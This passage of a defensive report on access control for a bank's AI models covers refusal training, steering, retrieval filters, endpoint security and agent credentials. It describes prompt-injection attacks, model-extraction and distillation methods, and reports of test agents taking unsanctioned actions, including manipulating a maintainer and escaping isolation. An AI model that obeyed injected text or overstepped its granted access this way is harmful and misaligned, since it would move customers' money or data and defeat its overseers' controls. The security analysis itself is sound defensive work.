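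A word's relative probability is its probability divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all possible next words. For each word, the system takes the smaller of the two models' relative probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a clerk types "The fraud team reviews transfers above" and the model trained on fraud reports gives the true threshold a relative probability of 5,000. The other model, which was not trained on it, gives it 2. The system uses the 2, whereas an ordinary average would be 2,501, which would still make the threshold very likely to appear.

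Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the rescaling can raise a word's relative probability again. Let M be the typical disagreement between the two models, measured as the geometric mean, over all words, of the larger relative probability divided by the smaller. When the system uses the minimum, a word's relative probability in the combined model is at most √M times its value in either original model. If M is 4, the threshold's value can rise from 2 to no more than 4. No other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower limit.

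A group would also be unable to access its own documents through the combined model. To prevent this, the researchers copy the half that was not trained on those documents and fine-tune the copy on them, for that group's use only.

They tested the method on recipes and film reviews, with each type of dish or each film as a separate access group. In the table, lower perplexity means better predictions on permitted topics. The attack score measures how well an attacker can tell real secrets from false ones, and 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing.

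| Model | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no safeguards | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Separate model per group | 27.9 | 54.2 | – | – |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA kept most of the benefit of training on all the data. But the base model had only 117 million weights, the method runs two models for every answer, and the researchers did not test it for users with several permissions.

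A more basic problem for a bank is that the proof helps only if the two halves share no secrets. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations to meet this condition because their documents cover varied topics. But at Larkfield, a customer who reports a stolen card may appear in a call transcript, a fraud report and a loan file. If those files are in different halves, both models may learn the customer's details, and the minimum will no longer hide them.

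### Training the model to refuse

Other methods give one model all the information and train it to release each part only to permitted users. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to release restricted knowledge only when the request includes an assigned key. A single key that unlocks everything suits a system with two levels of user, but most banks have many more levels.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed *Chain-of-Authorization* for more complicated permissions. The model's input includes the user's permissions. Before answering, the model must write down which permission the question requires, which ones the user has and whether they match. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of users with the right permission, the wrong permission and no permission.

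They then tested three Chain-of-Authorization models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with a separate permission for each subject. For users with permission for the wrong subject, forbidden requests succeeded at most 0.27% of the time, even with prompts designed to defeat the refusal. The same requests succeeded against SudoLM 79% to 100% of the time with no special prompting, although its key was not designed for this kind of test. Users with no permission at all succeeded up to 9.1% of the time on the smallest Chain-of-Authorization model, which has 1.7 billion weights, and at most 0.27% of the time on the two larger ones.

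Li and colleagues also altered the model's written reasoning to test whether it controls the answer. When they inserted a false statement that the permissions did not match, refusals of legitimate requests rose from 0% to 100%, so the model appears to follow its written decision. This could be a weakness, because an attacker who got the model to write that the permissions matched might also get the restricted answer.

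*Role-Conditioned Refusals*, by Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), studies a task closer to a bank's work, in which a language model turns questions into database queries. The researchers gave each of 233 databases four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. In one design, a single model wrote the query and decided whether to allow it. In another, a second model checked the query against the user's permissions. The second design was more reliable when the models were given no worked examples, but it still let through about 5% to 16% of the queries it should have refused. Longer and more complex policies made all the designs less reliable.

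Klisura and colleagues graded the models' decisions with a conventional program that compares the tables and columns in a query with the role's permissions. A bank could leave the same check to the database's own permissions. The model could then write any query, and the database would reject those that touch a forbidden column.

### Steering the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read so far. Two related projects found that the same question produces measurably different activations depending on the permissions of the user described in the prompt. Both use these differences to steer the model towards a permitted answer without retraining it.

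In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate an average activation for each of five departments. When a user asks a question, the system measures how far the model's activations are from the average for that user's department. If the distance is small, the model answers normally. If it is very large, the system refuses. For distances in between, the system moves the activations towards that average and away from the other departments' averages.

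The method reduced the violation rate to between 0.5% and 0.9% on three models and made them 10% to 25% slower. The rate counts restricted terms in the output, not answers that leak something, so it can miss a secret revealed in other words. When users pretended to hold another role, 8% to 10% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 90% without the method.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a much smaller part of the activations. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation due to permissions. PERMIT learns a correction for each permission level and applies it only within a small set of such dimensions. On medical records with four roles and four levels of permission, the better version of PERMIT leaked restricted information in 0.0% of test answers with a Llama model and 2.5% with a Qwen model. With the rules stated in the prompt instead, the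 leakage rates were 9.0% and 42.2%. When attackers told the Llama model to ignore the rules, leakage with PERMIT was 1.0%.

Sun and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee and recommend adding the method to existing access controls rather than replacing them. This is sensible because the restricted records are still in the prompt when the model writes its answer.

### Filtering documents at retrieval

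A bank can avoid much of this by keeping protected documents out of training. It can instead store them in a searchable index and give the model only the relevant ones when someone asks a question. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

Suppose a Larkfield clerk asks why the bank declined a customer's payment. The system identifies the clerk from the login, then searches only documents the clerk may read. It adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model answers from them. If the explanation is in a fraud report that the clerk may not read, the model never receives it, so it can't reveal it. When the clerk changes jobs, the bank can update the clerk's permissions without retraining the model.

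Retrieval can't fully replace training. Segal and colleagues note that retrieval alone may not teach a model an organisation's writing style or specialist vocabulary, and Bhatt and colleagues see it as a complement to fine-tuning. Larkfield can fine-tune its assistant on cleaned transcripts that every clerk may read, while keeping fraud reports and loan files in the retrieval index.

The filter works only if its permissions are correct at the time of the query. Many systems copy permissions into the index on a schedule, because checking the original store for each document takes time. If Larkfield's index updates at midnight, an analyst who leaves the fraud team at nine in the morning can retrieve fraud reports for another 15 hours. The system could use the index to find candidate documents, then check the current permission for each one before passing it to the model. Bhatt and colleagues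 list changing and incorrect permissions as problems for future work.

Retrieval also makes old permission mistakes easier to find. If someone left a salary spreadsheet open to all staff years ago, few people would come across it by browsing, but an assistant can find it within seconds. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Microsoft's Copilot could let customers' employees read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

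A shared cache can bypass the filter. To save computing time, a system may store an answer and reuse it when someone asks the same question. If a fraud analyst asks first, a clerk who asks later could receive an answer based on fraud reports. The bank can prevent this by keeping separate caches for people with different permissions, or by checking that the new user is allowed to see the documents behind a stored answer before reusing it.

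Even a filter that works correctly may let the model infer sensitive information from documents the user is permitted to read. For example, a clerk may be allowed to read both the staff leave calendar and a notice that the bank has suspended someone at the Albany branch. An assistant that compares the two could name the person. Requirement 7 and section 500.7 deal with access to data and systems, not with what people deduce from them, and the clerk could have made the same comparison without the assistant. If two documents together would reveal something the clerk shouldn't know, the bank has to restrict one of them.

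An assistant's answer may be seen by people other than the user who asked. Bhatt and colleagues argue that an assistant drafting an email from Alice to Bob should use only documents both are allowed to read, unless Alice explicitly consents to share more. They describe an attack in which Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue. The assistant finds that it is $7 million and proposes a meeting on 7 May, which reveals the figure to Bob. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply. A filter that checked only Alice's permissions would allow this, because she is allowed to read the revenue figure.

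Some developers use a language model as the filter. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a system of this kind, which made the right access decision 85% of the time on synthetic roles and documents. Fixed role-based rules did slightly better on the same data. A model may help spot sensitive content that someone has labelled wrongly, but it is a poor substitute for an existing permission list.

### Enforced decisions and learned refusals

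An assessor would want to know whether the access decision happens inside or outside the model. With separate adapters or a retrieval filter, ordinary software checks the user's identity against a list of permissions and loads the adapter or document only if the list allows it, so the wording of the user's prompt can't change the result. With a trained refusal, the model already holds the information and has to recognise each request it should decline. Steering is similar, because it changes how likely the model is to use information it already has.

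The two kinds of control need different evidence. For an enforced decision, an assessor can read the configuration, sign in as a clerk and confirm that the system refuses to load the fraud adapter. For a learned refusal, the only evidence comes from testing a sample of requests. Li and colleagues recorded no successful forbidden requests in some of their tests, which used 732 questions. By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in 732 independent trials is consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.4%. The tests also provide little evidence about kinds of request that the researchers did not try.

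Enforced controls also fail, for example when someone puts a fraud report in the call-centre folder and the clerks' adapter learns from it. But that mistake leaves a record, so a reviewer can find and correct it, whereas nobody can inspect a model's weights to find which requests it will wrongly answer.

### Can an error rate satisfy "deny by default"?

Section 500.7 has no equivalent of the "deny all" default in clause 7.3.3 of PCI DSS. It is debatable whether a model that wrongly answers 0.27% of forbidden requests could meet either rule.

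One argument for accepting a refusal-trained model as an access control is that no control is perfect. Software has bugs, administrators make mistakes, and PCI DSS requires regular reviews partly because firms are bound to grant some access wrongly. Authentication also depends on probability, since a thief has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a six-digit code, yet nobody concludes that such codes fail the standard. Section 500.7 requires firms to base their controls on a risk assessment, and executives certify only material compliance. If a refusal-trained model leaked less often than a badly maintained database, it would look arbitrary to ban the model and approve the database.

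The case against is that a refusal-trained model has the opposite default. It can give the restricted answer unless something in the request triggers a refusal, so an unfamiliar request may get through. Its errors also differ from bugs, which are departures from the design that the bank can fix, because a model with an error rate is working as designed. The comparison with a six-digit code also fails, because a thief's skill doesn't change the odds of guessing a code. A model's error rate depends on what people ask, and attackers can keep rewording their requests. Even if each attempt had an independent 0.27% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Jayaraman and colleagues reject probabilistic solutions to access control for similar reasons.

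For card data, the second argument is stronger. Clause 7.3.3 concerns what happens when no rule grants access, and a low average error rate doesn't establish that. Larkfield could still train its assistant to refuse, as an extra layer behind an enforced filter. The bank has more room to argue under section 500.7, particularly if it has removed customer details from the training data and the model could reveal only minor internal information. It would have a much harder time explaining why a clerk's job requires access to a model trained on every customer's loan history, even if the model usually withholds that information.

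## How do the rules apply to inference endpoints?

Most people and programs at Larkfield use a model through its inference endpoint, so the bank makes most of its access decisions there. Requirement 7 and section 500.7 work well for a single request but less well for thousands, because a caller who is allowed to make each request can gradually learn how the model behaves.

### One payment through the fraud model

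Suppose a customer pays $86 at a shoe shop. Before approving the payment, Larkfield's payment system asks the fraud model for a score.

1. The payment system identifies itself. It could send an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it until the bank cancels it. Larkfield instead has the program collect a new token from the bank's login service every 15 minutes, so a stolen token soon stops working.
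2. A gateway, the program in front of the model, looks up the account's permissions. The account may request a score from the payment servers and do nothing else.
3. The gateway checks the account's quota. Larkfield handles up to 60 payments a second, and the gateway sends an alert at 150.
4. The model calculates a score from 0 to 999.
5. An output filter removes everything except the score. The model may also have calculated which details of the payment looked suspicious, which would help a criminal.
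6. The endpoint logs the time, the calling account, the model version and the score.

The quota triggers an alert instead of a block because blocking could do more harm than the extra requests. On an unusually busy day, a block would force the bank to decline good payments or approve some without a score.

If the endpoint is in scope for PCI DSS, the payment system's account falls under clause 7.2.5, which limits the account's access to what the program needs to operate. NIST's draft guidance on AI systems that make predictions (2026) suggests giving each inference service an identity that no other program shares. Larkfield should also give each program that calls an inference service its own identity. If the payment system shared a key with a monthly reporting program, the bank couldn't tell from the log which of them had made a request, or cancel a leaked key without interrupting payments.

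### Calling, configuring, reading logs and downloading

Permission to call a model shouldn't include permission to change its settings, read its logs or download it. The support assistant's settings include its system prompt, the standing instructions that the bank's software adds to every conversation. Larkfield might divide the permissions like this:

| Account | Ask questions | Change the settings | Read the logs | Download the weights |
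|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Yes | – | – | – |
| Developers | On a test copy | Propose changes | – | – |
| Release manager | – | Approve changes | – | – |
| Quality reviewers | – | – | A masked sample | – |
| Security investigators | – | – | Full records for one case, for a limited time | – |
| Inference service | – | – | Adds entries only | Loads the approved version |

Someone who can change an endpoint's settings can do serious damage without touching the model's weights. If a bank declines payments that score above 700, an insider could raise that threshold to 950 and let many fraudulent payments through. Checking the hash of the weights file would not reveal the change. An account that can change these settings is probably a privileged account under Part 500.

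### Logs of prompts and answers

The fraud model's log can be short, but the support assistant's log may contain whole conversations. If a clerk pastes in a customer's name and full card number, the log contains both cardholder data and NPI. Even if the clerk's prompt contains no sensitive data, the answer might include an account number that the model memorised in training.

If 500 clerks each ask a model 60 questions a day, its log will hold about 7.5 million exchanges after 250 working days. An engineer who can search the whole log can see far more customers' information than any clerk can. If the log contains card numbers, letting the engineer search it freely also conflicts with clause 7.2.6, which allows only the responsible administrators to query stored card data directly.

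Card verification codes are a bigger problem because Requirement 3.3.1 bans storing them after authorisation, and the exception for issuers is unlikely to cover a help-desk log. The bank should therefore remove card numbers and codes before it writes the log, because a nightly clean-up would run only after the bank had stored them.

Larkfield could also keep two logs. One would record who called the model and when, which is enough for most access reviews. The other would contain the conversations, be open to fewer people, and be deleted sooner.

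### Customers who use a public chatbot

If Larkfield puts a version of the assistant on its website, it doesn't have to assign each customer a job function or review their access every six months, because Requirement 7 does not apply to "consumers (cardholders)", according to the overview reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 7*. Section 500.7 probably doesn't treat customers as users either, since they don't take part in the bank's business.

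Clause 7.2.5 still applies to the chatbot's service account if the account can reach card data. The account may be able to read every customer's records, so if the model chooses which record to fetch, a customer could type someone else's name and receive that person's balance. Larkfield should take the customer number from the login and have ordinary software fetch only that customer's record. A visitor who hasn't logged in should get only general information.

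Other rules govern the customers' side of the system. Section 500.2 requires the bank's cybersecurity programme to protect NPI from customers as well, and PCI DSS Requirement 6 covers the security of the chatbot's software.

### What permitted queries can reveal

Neither Requirement 7 nor section 500.7 limits how many permitted requests a caller may make. Suppose a dishonest employee can send invented payments to the fraud model and wants to know the largest amount it will approve at a certain shop. If that amount is between $0 and $1,024, ten requests are enough to find it to within a dollar, because each one halves the remaining range. This works even if the endpoint returns only "approve" or "decline".

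A criminal with stolen cards can make a cruder version of this attack without access to the endpoint, since the payment system requests a score for every purchase. The payment system's quota won't reveal the attack, because ten purchases are too few to stand out among millions, so Larkfield also needs limits on each card and each shop.

Some attackers want to copy the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two commercial language models by using ordinary API access. At each step, a language model produces a list of h internal numbers. Its final layer, a table of weights W, converts them into a score for every word fragment in the model's vocabulary:

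scores = W × internal numbers

The vocabulary is much larger than h. A model might have 100,000 fragments but only a few thousand internal numbers. Each list of scores depends on just h numbers, so once an attacker has collected h sufficiently different lists, every new list is a combination of those. The number of lists needed to reach this point reveals h. The collected lists also reveal W, except for an unknown h × h transformation.

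The commercial APIs returned only the highest few scores, but they let callers raise the scores of chosen fragments. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising different fragments in turn. They extracted the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the value of h and estimated that extracting the full final layer would cost less than $2,000.

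OpenAI had approved the experiment on its models, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards. The final layer is a small part of a model and can't answer questions by itself. But the attack combined two features that each looked harmless, which is a good reason for an endpoint to return only what its callers need.

### The distillation campaigns

Someone can imitate a model without its weights by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

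Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives figures for five of them.

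| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

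The seventh, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba, which Anthropic first accused in June, did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. They quote a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

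Moonshot responded in July after a White House adviser accused it of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, a Moonshot employee pointed out that K3 came out only 15 days after Fable 5 became public. Other critics said that the US had shown no evidence and that copyright doesn't protect a model's output. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Moonshot's head of enterprise business attributed K3's performance to its original design. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusations and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

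The 15-day gap is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5. But it doesn't apply to the February accusation, which concerned earlier Claude models. Anthropic can count requests in its own records, but outsiders have to trust it when it links those requests to particular companies. The records are weaker evidence of how much Claude's answers improved those companies' models. 李 reports that even an OpenAI strategist who criticised K3 conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

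US agencies took Anthropic's side in September, when a joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In October, members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill under which NIST would develop guidance on the problem (Johnson, 2026, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

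### Prompts that reach another company

The campaigns also exposed the data of people who had no part in them. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model. One engineer's requests included internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations, including names and contact details, through Claude to produce training data.

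If Larkfield uses an outside model, it can control who at the bank calls the endpoint, but it can't see where the provider sends the prompts. Its contract with the provider should name every company that may receive them, and the bank's own software should remove card numbers from prompts before sending them.

### Rate limits, identity checks and monitoring

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. Under a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account per day, one account would need about 44 years to make 16 million exchanges, but 24,000 accounts could make them in less than a day. The accounts Anthropic described in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each over the whole campaign, so most could have stayed under that limit.

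Rate limits therefore depend on identity checks, which make each extra account harder to get. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. It now asks customers to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. These checks are less effective against resellers who use keys stolen from real customers, because the accounts belong to companies that have already passed them.

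Cross-account monitoring looks for signs that supposedly separate customers are working together. Anthropic found accounts linked to DeepSeek that had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Identifying the organisation behind a group of accounts may be better than banning the accounts as they turn up. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

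NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and comparing activity across AI companies and cloud platforms. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. Larkfield shouldn't alter its fraud model's answers this way, because after a false alarm it would be using wrong scores on real payments.

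In other respects the bank has an easier job than an AI company. It creates every account that can call its models, so nobody can sign up for thousands of them. It also knows what normal use looks like. If a clerk who usually asks 60 questions a day asks 2,000, the bank can pause the account and call the clerk's manager. NIST's draft recommends automated monitoring of this kind to catch possible attempts to extract information about the model.

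### Stolen keys and open endpoints

Someone with a stolen API key gets the same access as the program it belongs to. In one case described in Anthropic's September report, criminals took AI keys from the software vendors of companies they had broken into. They then used one key for about three weeks to help attack other organisations.

Keys are often easy to find because programmers leave them in code and data. One criminal in the same report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for embedded secrets. Ayrey's search of public datasets on Hugging Face shows how common the mistake is.

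The 15-minute tokens Larkfield uses would make a three-week misuse much harder. A thief would need about 2,000 of them in succession, or the longer-lasting credential that the payment system uses to get them. The bank should protect that credential most carefully and accept it only from the payment servers.

An endpoint without authentication is worse, because an attacker doesn't have to steal anything to use it. This can happen when a data scientist starts a test copy of the support assistant on a cloud server, leaves it open to the internet and forgets about it. Anyone who finds the address can use the model at the bank's expense and try to extract customer details that it memorised. If the server is in scope for PCI DSS, the open endpoint violates the "deny all" default required by clause 7.3.3.

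A review of accounts won't reveal this mistake, because the test copy has no accounts. To find it, Larkfield would have to compare its list of approved endpoints with what is running, and scan its own internet addresses from outside. It could prevent most such cases by blocking data scientists' accounts from giving any server a public address.

### Access for vetted users

AI companies also block certain subjects for most customers and open them to those they have vetted. They do this because a question about how a virus spreads could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two.

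Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an early version of this. Separate AI models called classifiers check inputs and outputs in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Customers with a legitimate business need can apply for an exemption. Staff examine whether the organisation is genuine, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information. Information security matters here because a thief who steals an exempt customer's key also gets the exemption. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets for such keys.

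In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires checking both the account and the institution, and keeping enough data to identify misuse. It adds that other AI companies have taken similar steps. But the retained logs will contain unpublished research, which the provider then has to protect.

Vetted access resembles role-based access control because both give permissions to an approved category of user. But a bank assigns its own employees' roles and knows from its personnel records when someone changes jobs. An AI company judges strangers, often from documents they supply, and may not hear when a researcher leaves an approved laboratory. Access under Requirement 7 and section 500.7 is based on a person's job, while vetted access also depends on whether the customer is trustworthy and can keep a key safe.

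Vetted access also lacks a strict default. Software can enforce the list of exempt customers, but everyone else faces a classifier that makes mistakes. In a public test of earlier classifiers, Anthropic found that 339 people got past them on the first of eight forbidden questions. The classifiers were still a substantial obstacle, since only four people got answers to all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours.

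Larkfield's security team might apply for access to restricted hacking capabilities to test the bank's own systems. If the provider approves the bank as a whole, Larkfield still has to decide which employees may use the exemption. It could create a role for two or three testers, give each a separate key that expires when the test ends, and keep the exemption off the account that clerks use for everyday questions.

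## What changes when the AI system holds an account?

Larkfield's refund agent reads complaints, decides what to do and moves money through its own account. Anyone who writes to the bank can therefore influence those decisions. The bank has to ask what the account would allow if the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

### Three ways to give the agent access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to lend it an employee's login. Suppose Larkfield uses the login of a supervisor who can refund up to $5,000, read every customer's record and change addresses. The agent can now do all of this, and its $200 limit exists only in its written instructions. The log records the agent's refunds under the supervisor's name, which defeats the purpose of the unique IDs in clause 8.2.1 of PCI DSS. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, describes lending credentials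 to agents as common and warns that it leaves nobody clearly accountable.

Larkfield's current design, a separate service account, solves the logging problem. The payment system can also enforce the $200 limit. But the agent uses the same account for everyone, so it can read any customer's payments and refund any of them. At one $200 refund every ten seconds, it could refund $576,000 in eight hours.

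The bank could instead give the agent short-lived tokens for each case:

1. A customer logs in and complains that a shoe shop charged $86 twice.
2. Ordinary software takes the customer number from the login and issues a token that can only read that customer's recent payments.
3. The agent finds the duplicate charge and proposes a refund.
4. The software checks that the payment belongs to this customer, is no more than $200 and has not already been refunded. It then issues a second token for one refund of that payment, valid for five minutes.
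5. The payment system checks the token, returns the money and marks the token as used.

As with the website chatbot, the model must not choose the customer number, or it would have the same access as the broad service account.

| | Employee's login | Broad service account | Limited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the agent can read | All the supervisor's | Every customer's payments | One customer's recent payments |
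| Largest single refund | $5,000 | $200 | $86 in this case |
| Name in the log | The supervisor's | The agent's | The agent's, with the customer and payment |
| How to stop the agent | Disable the supervisor's login | Disable the account | Stop issuing tokens; the last refund token expires within five minutes |

Limited tokens don't improve the agent's judgement. A customer with a convincing false complaint may still get $86, and can try again with another payment. Larkfield also needs a monthly limit per customer, which the payment system should enforce.

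### An authorised account and an attacker's instruction

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. In the classic example, a user who can't write to a billing file asks a compiler to save its output there. The compiler has permission to write to the file, so the operating system lets it overwrite the bills.

AI agents are easy to confuse in this way because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that the model treats as an instruction. The attack is indirect if the text is in something the model reads while working, such as an email or web page.

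Suppose a complaint contains a passage that looks like a note from Larkfield's refunds department, and the agent obeys it by requesting a $200 refund from the payment system. The payment system recognises the account, confirms that it may issue refunds of that size and pays. The access check passes because it compares the account with the action and has no information about who wanted the action. Filtering documents by permission wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is supposed to read the complaint.

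If the agent uses the supervisor's login, the attacker might get it to change another customer's address. If it uses the broad service account, it could look up another customer's payments and include them in its reply. If it uses limited tokens, the attacker can get only their own payment refunded and see only their own records.

The malicious text can also come from a tool's description. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A tool advertised as a source of random facts later changed its description, which caused an assistant to send a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so asking for approval gave no protection. Larkfield should review changes to tool descriptions as it reviews changes to code.

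In tests by NIST in January 2025, new attacks on agents succeeded 81% of the time, according to the consultancy IDMWorks. Models have changed a lot since, so that rate is a poor estimate for a current agent. Attacks have continued, however. SmarterArticles cites a report by the security company Check Point in which detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Better detection could explain some of that rise.

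### Unsanctioned actions without an attacker

An agent can misuse its access without any malicious input. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Another began a campaign to manipulate a project's maintainer into giving approval.

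The agents didn't have to escape their test environment to do this. Bhushan writes that their available capability was "broader than" their "intended authority". The same would be true of a refund agent that could change addresses but had instructions not to.

The 8% rate doesn't apply to a bank, because an agent solving a hacking challenge has more reason to attack other systems than one processing refunds. But the incident is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. In a separate case that Bhushan cites, OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during research evaluations and reached other companies' systems. Narrow permissions would be less effective in a case like that, because an agent that breaks out of its environment may find other credentials to use.

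### The PCI Council's principles

The PCI Security Standards Council recommends giving AI systems their own credentials, which should be limited to a particular use and context and easy for the firm to track and revoke. Where possible, the firm should bind the credential to the system so that a thief can't use it elsewhere. The recommendation rules out using the supervisor's login, and the broad service account meets it only in part. That account is separate and revocable, but it is hardly specific to its context because it works for every customer.

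The Council also wants a single human to be responsible for what the AI does. Large teams often build and run these systems, so without a named person each team could blame another. At Larkfield, that person might be the head of card disputes, who understands refunds and can order the agent shut down. The data scientist who trained the model would be a worse choice, because they don't set refund policy. The firm should also log the agent's actions and, where possible, the prompts and reasoning behind them.

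An AI system should not give management approvals, because it can't accept responsibility. One agent should therefore not approve another agent's privileges under clause 7.2.3. An AI system may supply information for a decision and carry it out, so an agent could prepare the six-monthly access review under clause 7.2.4, but a manager has to acknowledge the result.

It is less clear whether the refund agent breaks this principle when it pays $86 without asking anyone. In the Council's example of software patching, a responsible human might approve each patch or, if a risk analysis supports it, give blanket approval. Larkfield can treat its refund policy as blanket approval if a manager has signed it and it states which cases qualify. If the policy only told the agent to be fair to customers, the agent would be making the manager's decision.

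Having a person approve every refund might not be safer. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A clerk who approves 500 small refunds a day probably won't notice an unusual one. Larkfield would do better to send people only unusual refunds, such as a customer's third in a month.

Finally, the Council advises firms to consider the AI as a potential "malicious insider" when they analyse threats and rehearse incidents. Firms can do this without believing that the model has bad intentions. Larkfield's security team would assume that the agent is trying to steal as much as it can, and would work out what its account allows and how long it would take someone to notice. The team should also practise switching the agent off.

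### How a person delegates to an agent

Sometimes an agent acts for an employee, such as when a clerk asks the refund agent to handle a case. If the agent uses the clerk's identity, which is called impersonation, the payment system can identify only the clerk. In delegation, the agent presents a token that identifies both the clerk and the agent.

Many companies issue such tokens through OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving programs limited access. In a process called token exchange, the agent's software sends the clerk's token and its own to an authorisation server. The server checks both and issues a new token with fewer permissions. Larkfield could configure the server to follow this rule:

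permissions in the token = clerk's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the task needs

If the clerk may refund $500, the agent may refund $200, and the disputed payment was $86, the token allows a refund of $86. The agent can't exceed its own limit when a clerk with a higher limit makes the request, and a clerk with no refund permission can't issue refunds through the agent.

The rule must change when a customer makes the request, because customers have no permission to issue refunds and the intersection would be empty. The bank authorizes the agent to issue refunds, and the customer's login determines whose payments the agent may see.

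Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, are often broad labels such as "refunds". NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request a more precise permission, such as one refund of one payment up to $86. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires the sender to prove that it holds a secret key linked to the token, so someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. Using this second extension would be one way to follow the Council's advice on bound credentials.

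### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside data and services. The refund agent might use one MCP server to look up payments and another to issue refunds. An authorisation server issues the tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that each MCP server then has to confirm that a token is valid and meant for that server, and apply its own policy to the request.

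A token's audience is its intended recipient. If the payment-lookup server accepted tokens meant for other services, someone could steal a token from a less important system and use it to read customers' payments. MCP has required audience-bound tokens since mid-2025, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, and the protocol's large revision of 28 July 2026 kept that rule.

MCP also addresses a version of the confused-deputy problem. An MCP server that connects users to another company's service may use the same client ID, the name under which a program registers, for all of them. If a user has already consented to that ID, an attacker could exploit that consent to get a token the user never agreed to. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* require such servers to get the user's consent for each newly registered program.

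These checks do not prevent prompt injection. If an attacker manipulates the agent into requesting a refund, the agent still sends a valid token to the right server. A bank also cannot assume that every MCP connection uses these checks, because the Model Context Protocol makes authorisation optional. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent are supposed to take their credentials from their environment, which could mean a long-lived key in a settings file. Larkfield would have to check each tool's credentials separately.

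### Agents that start other agents

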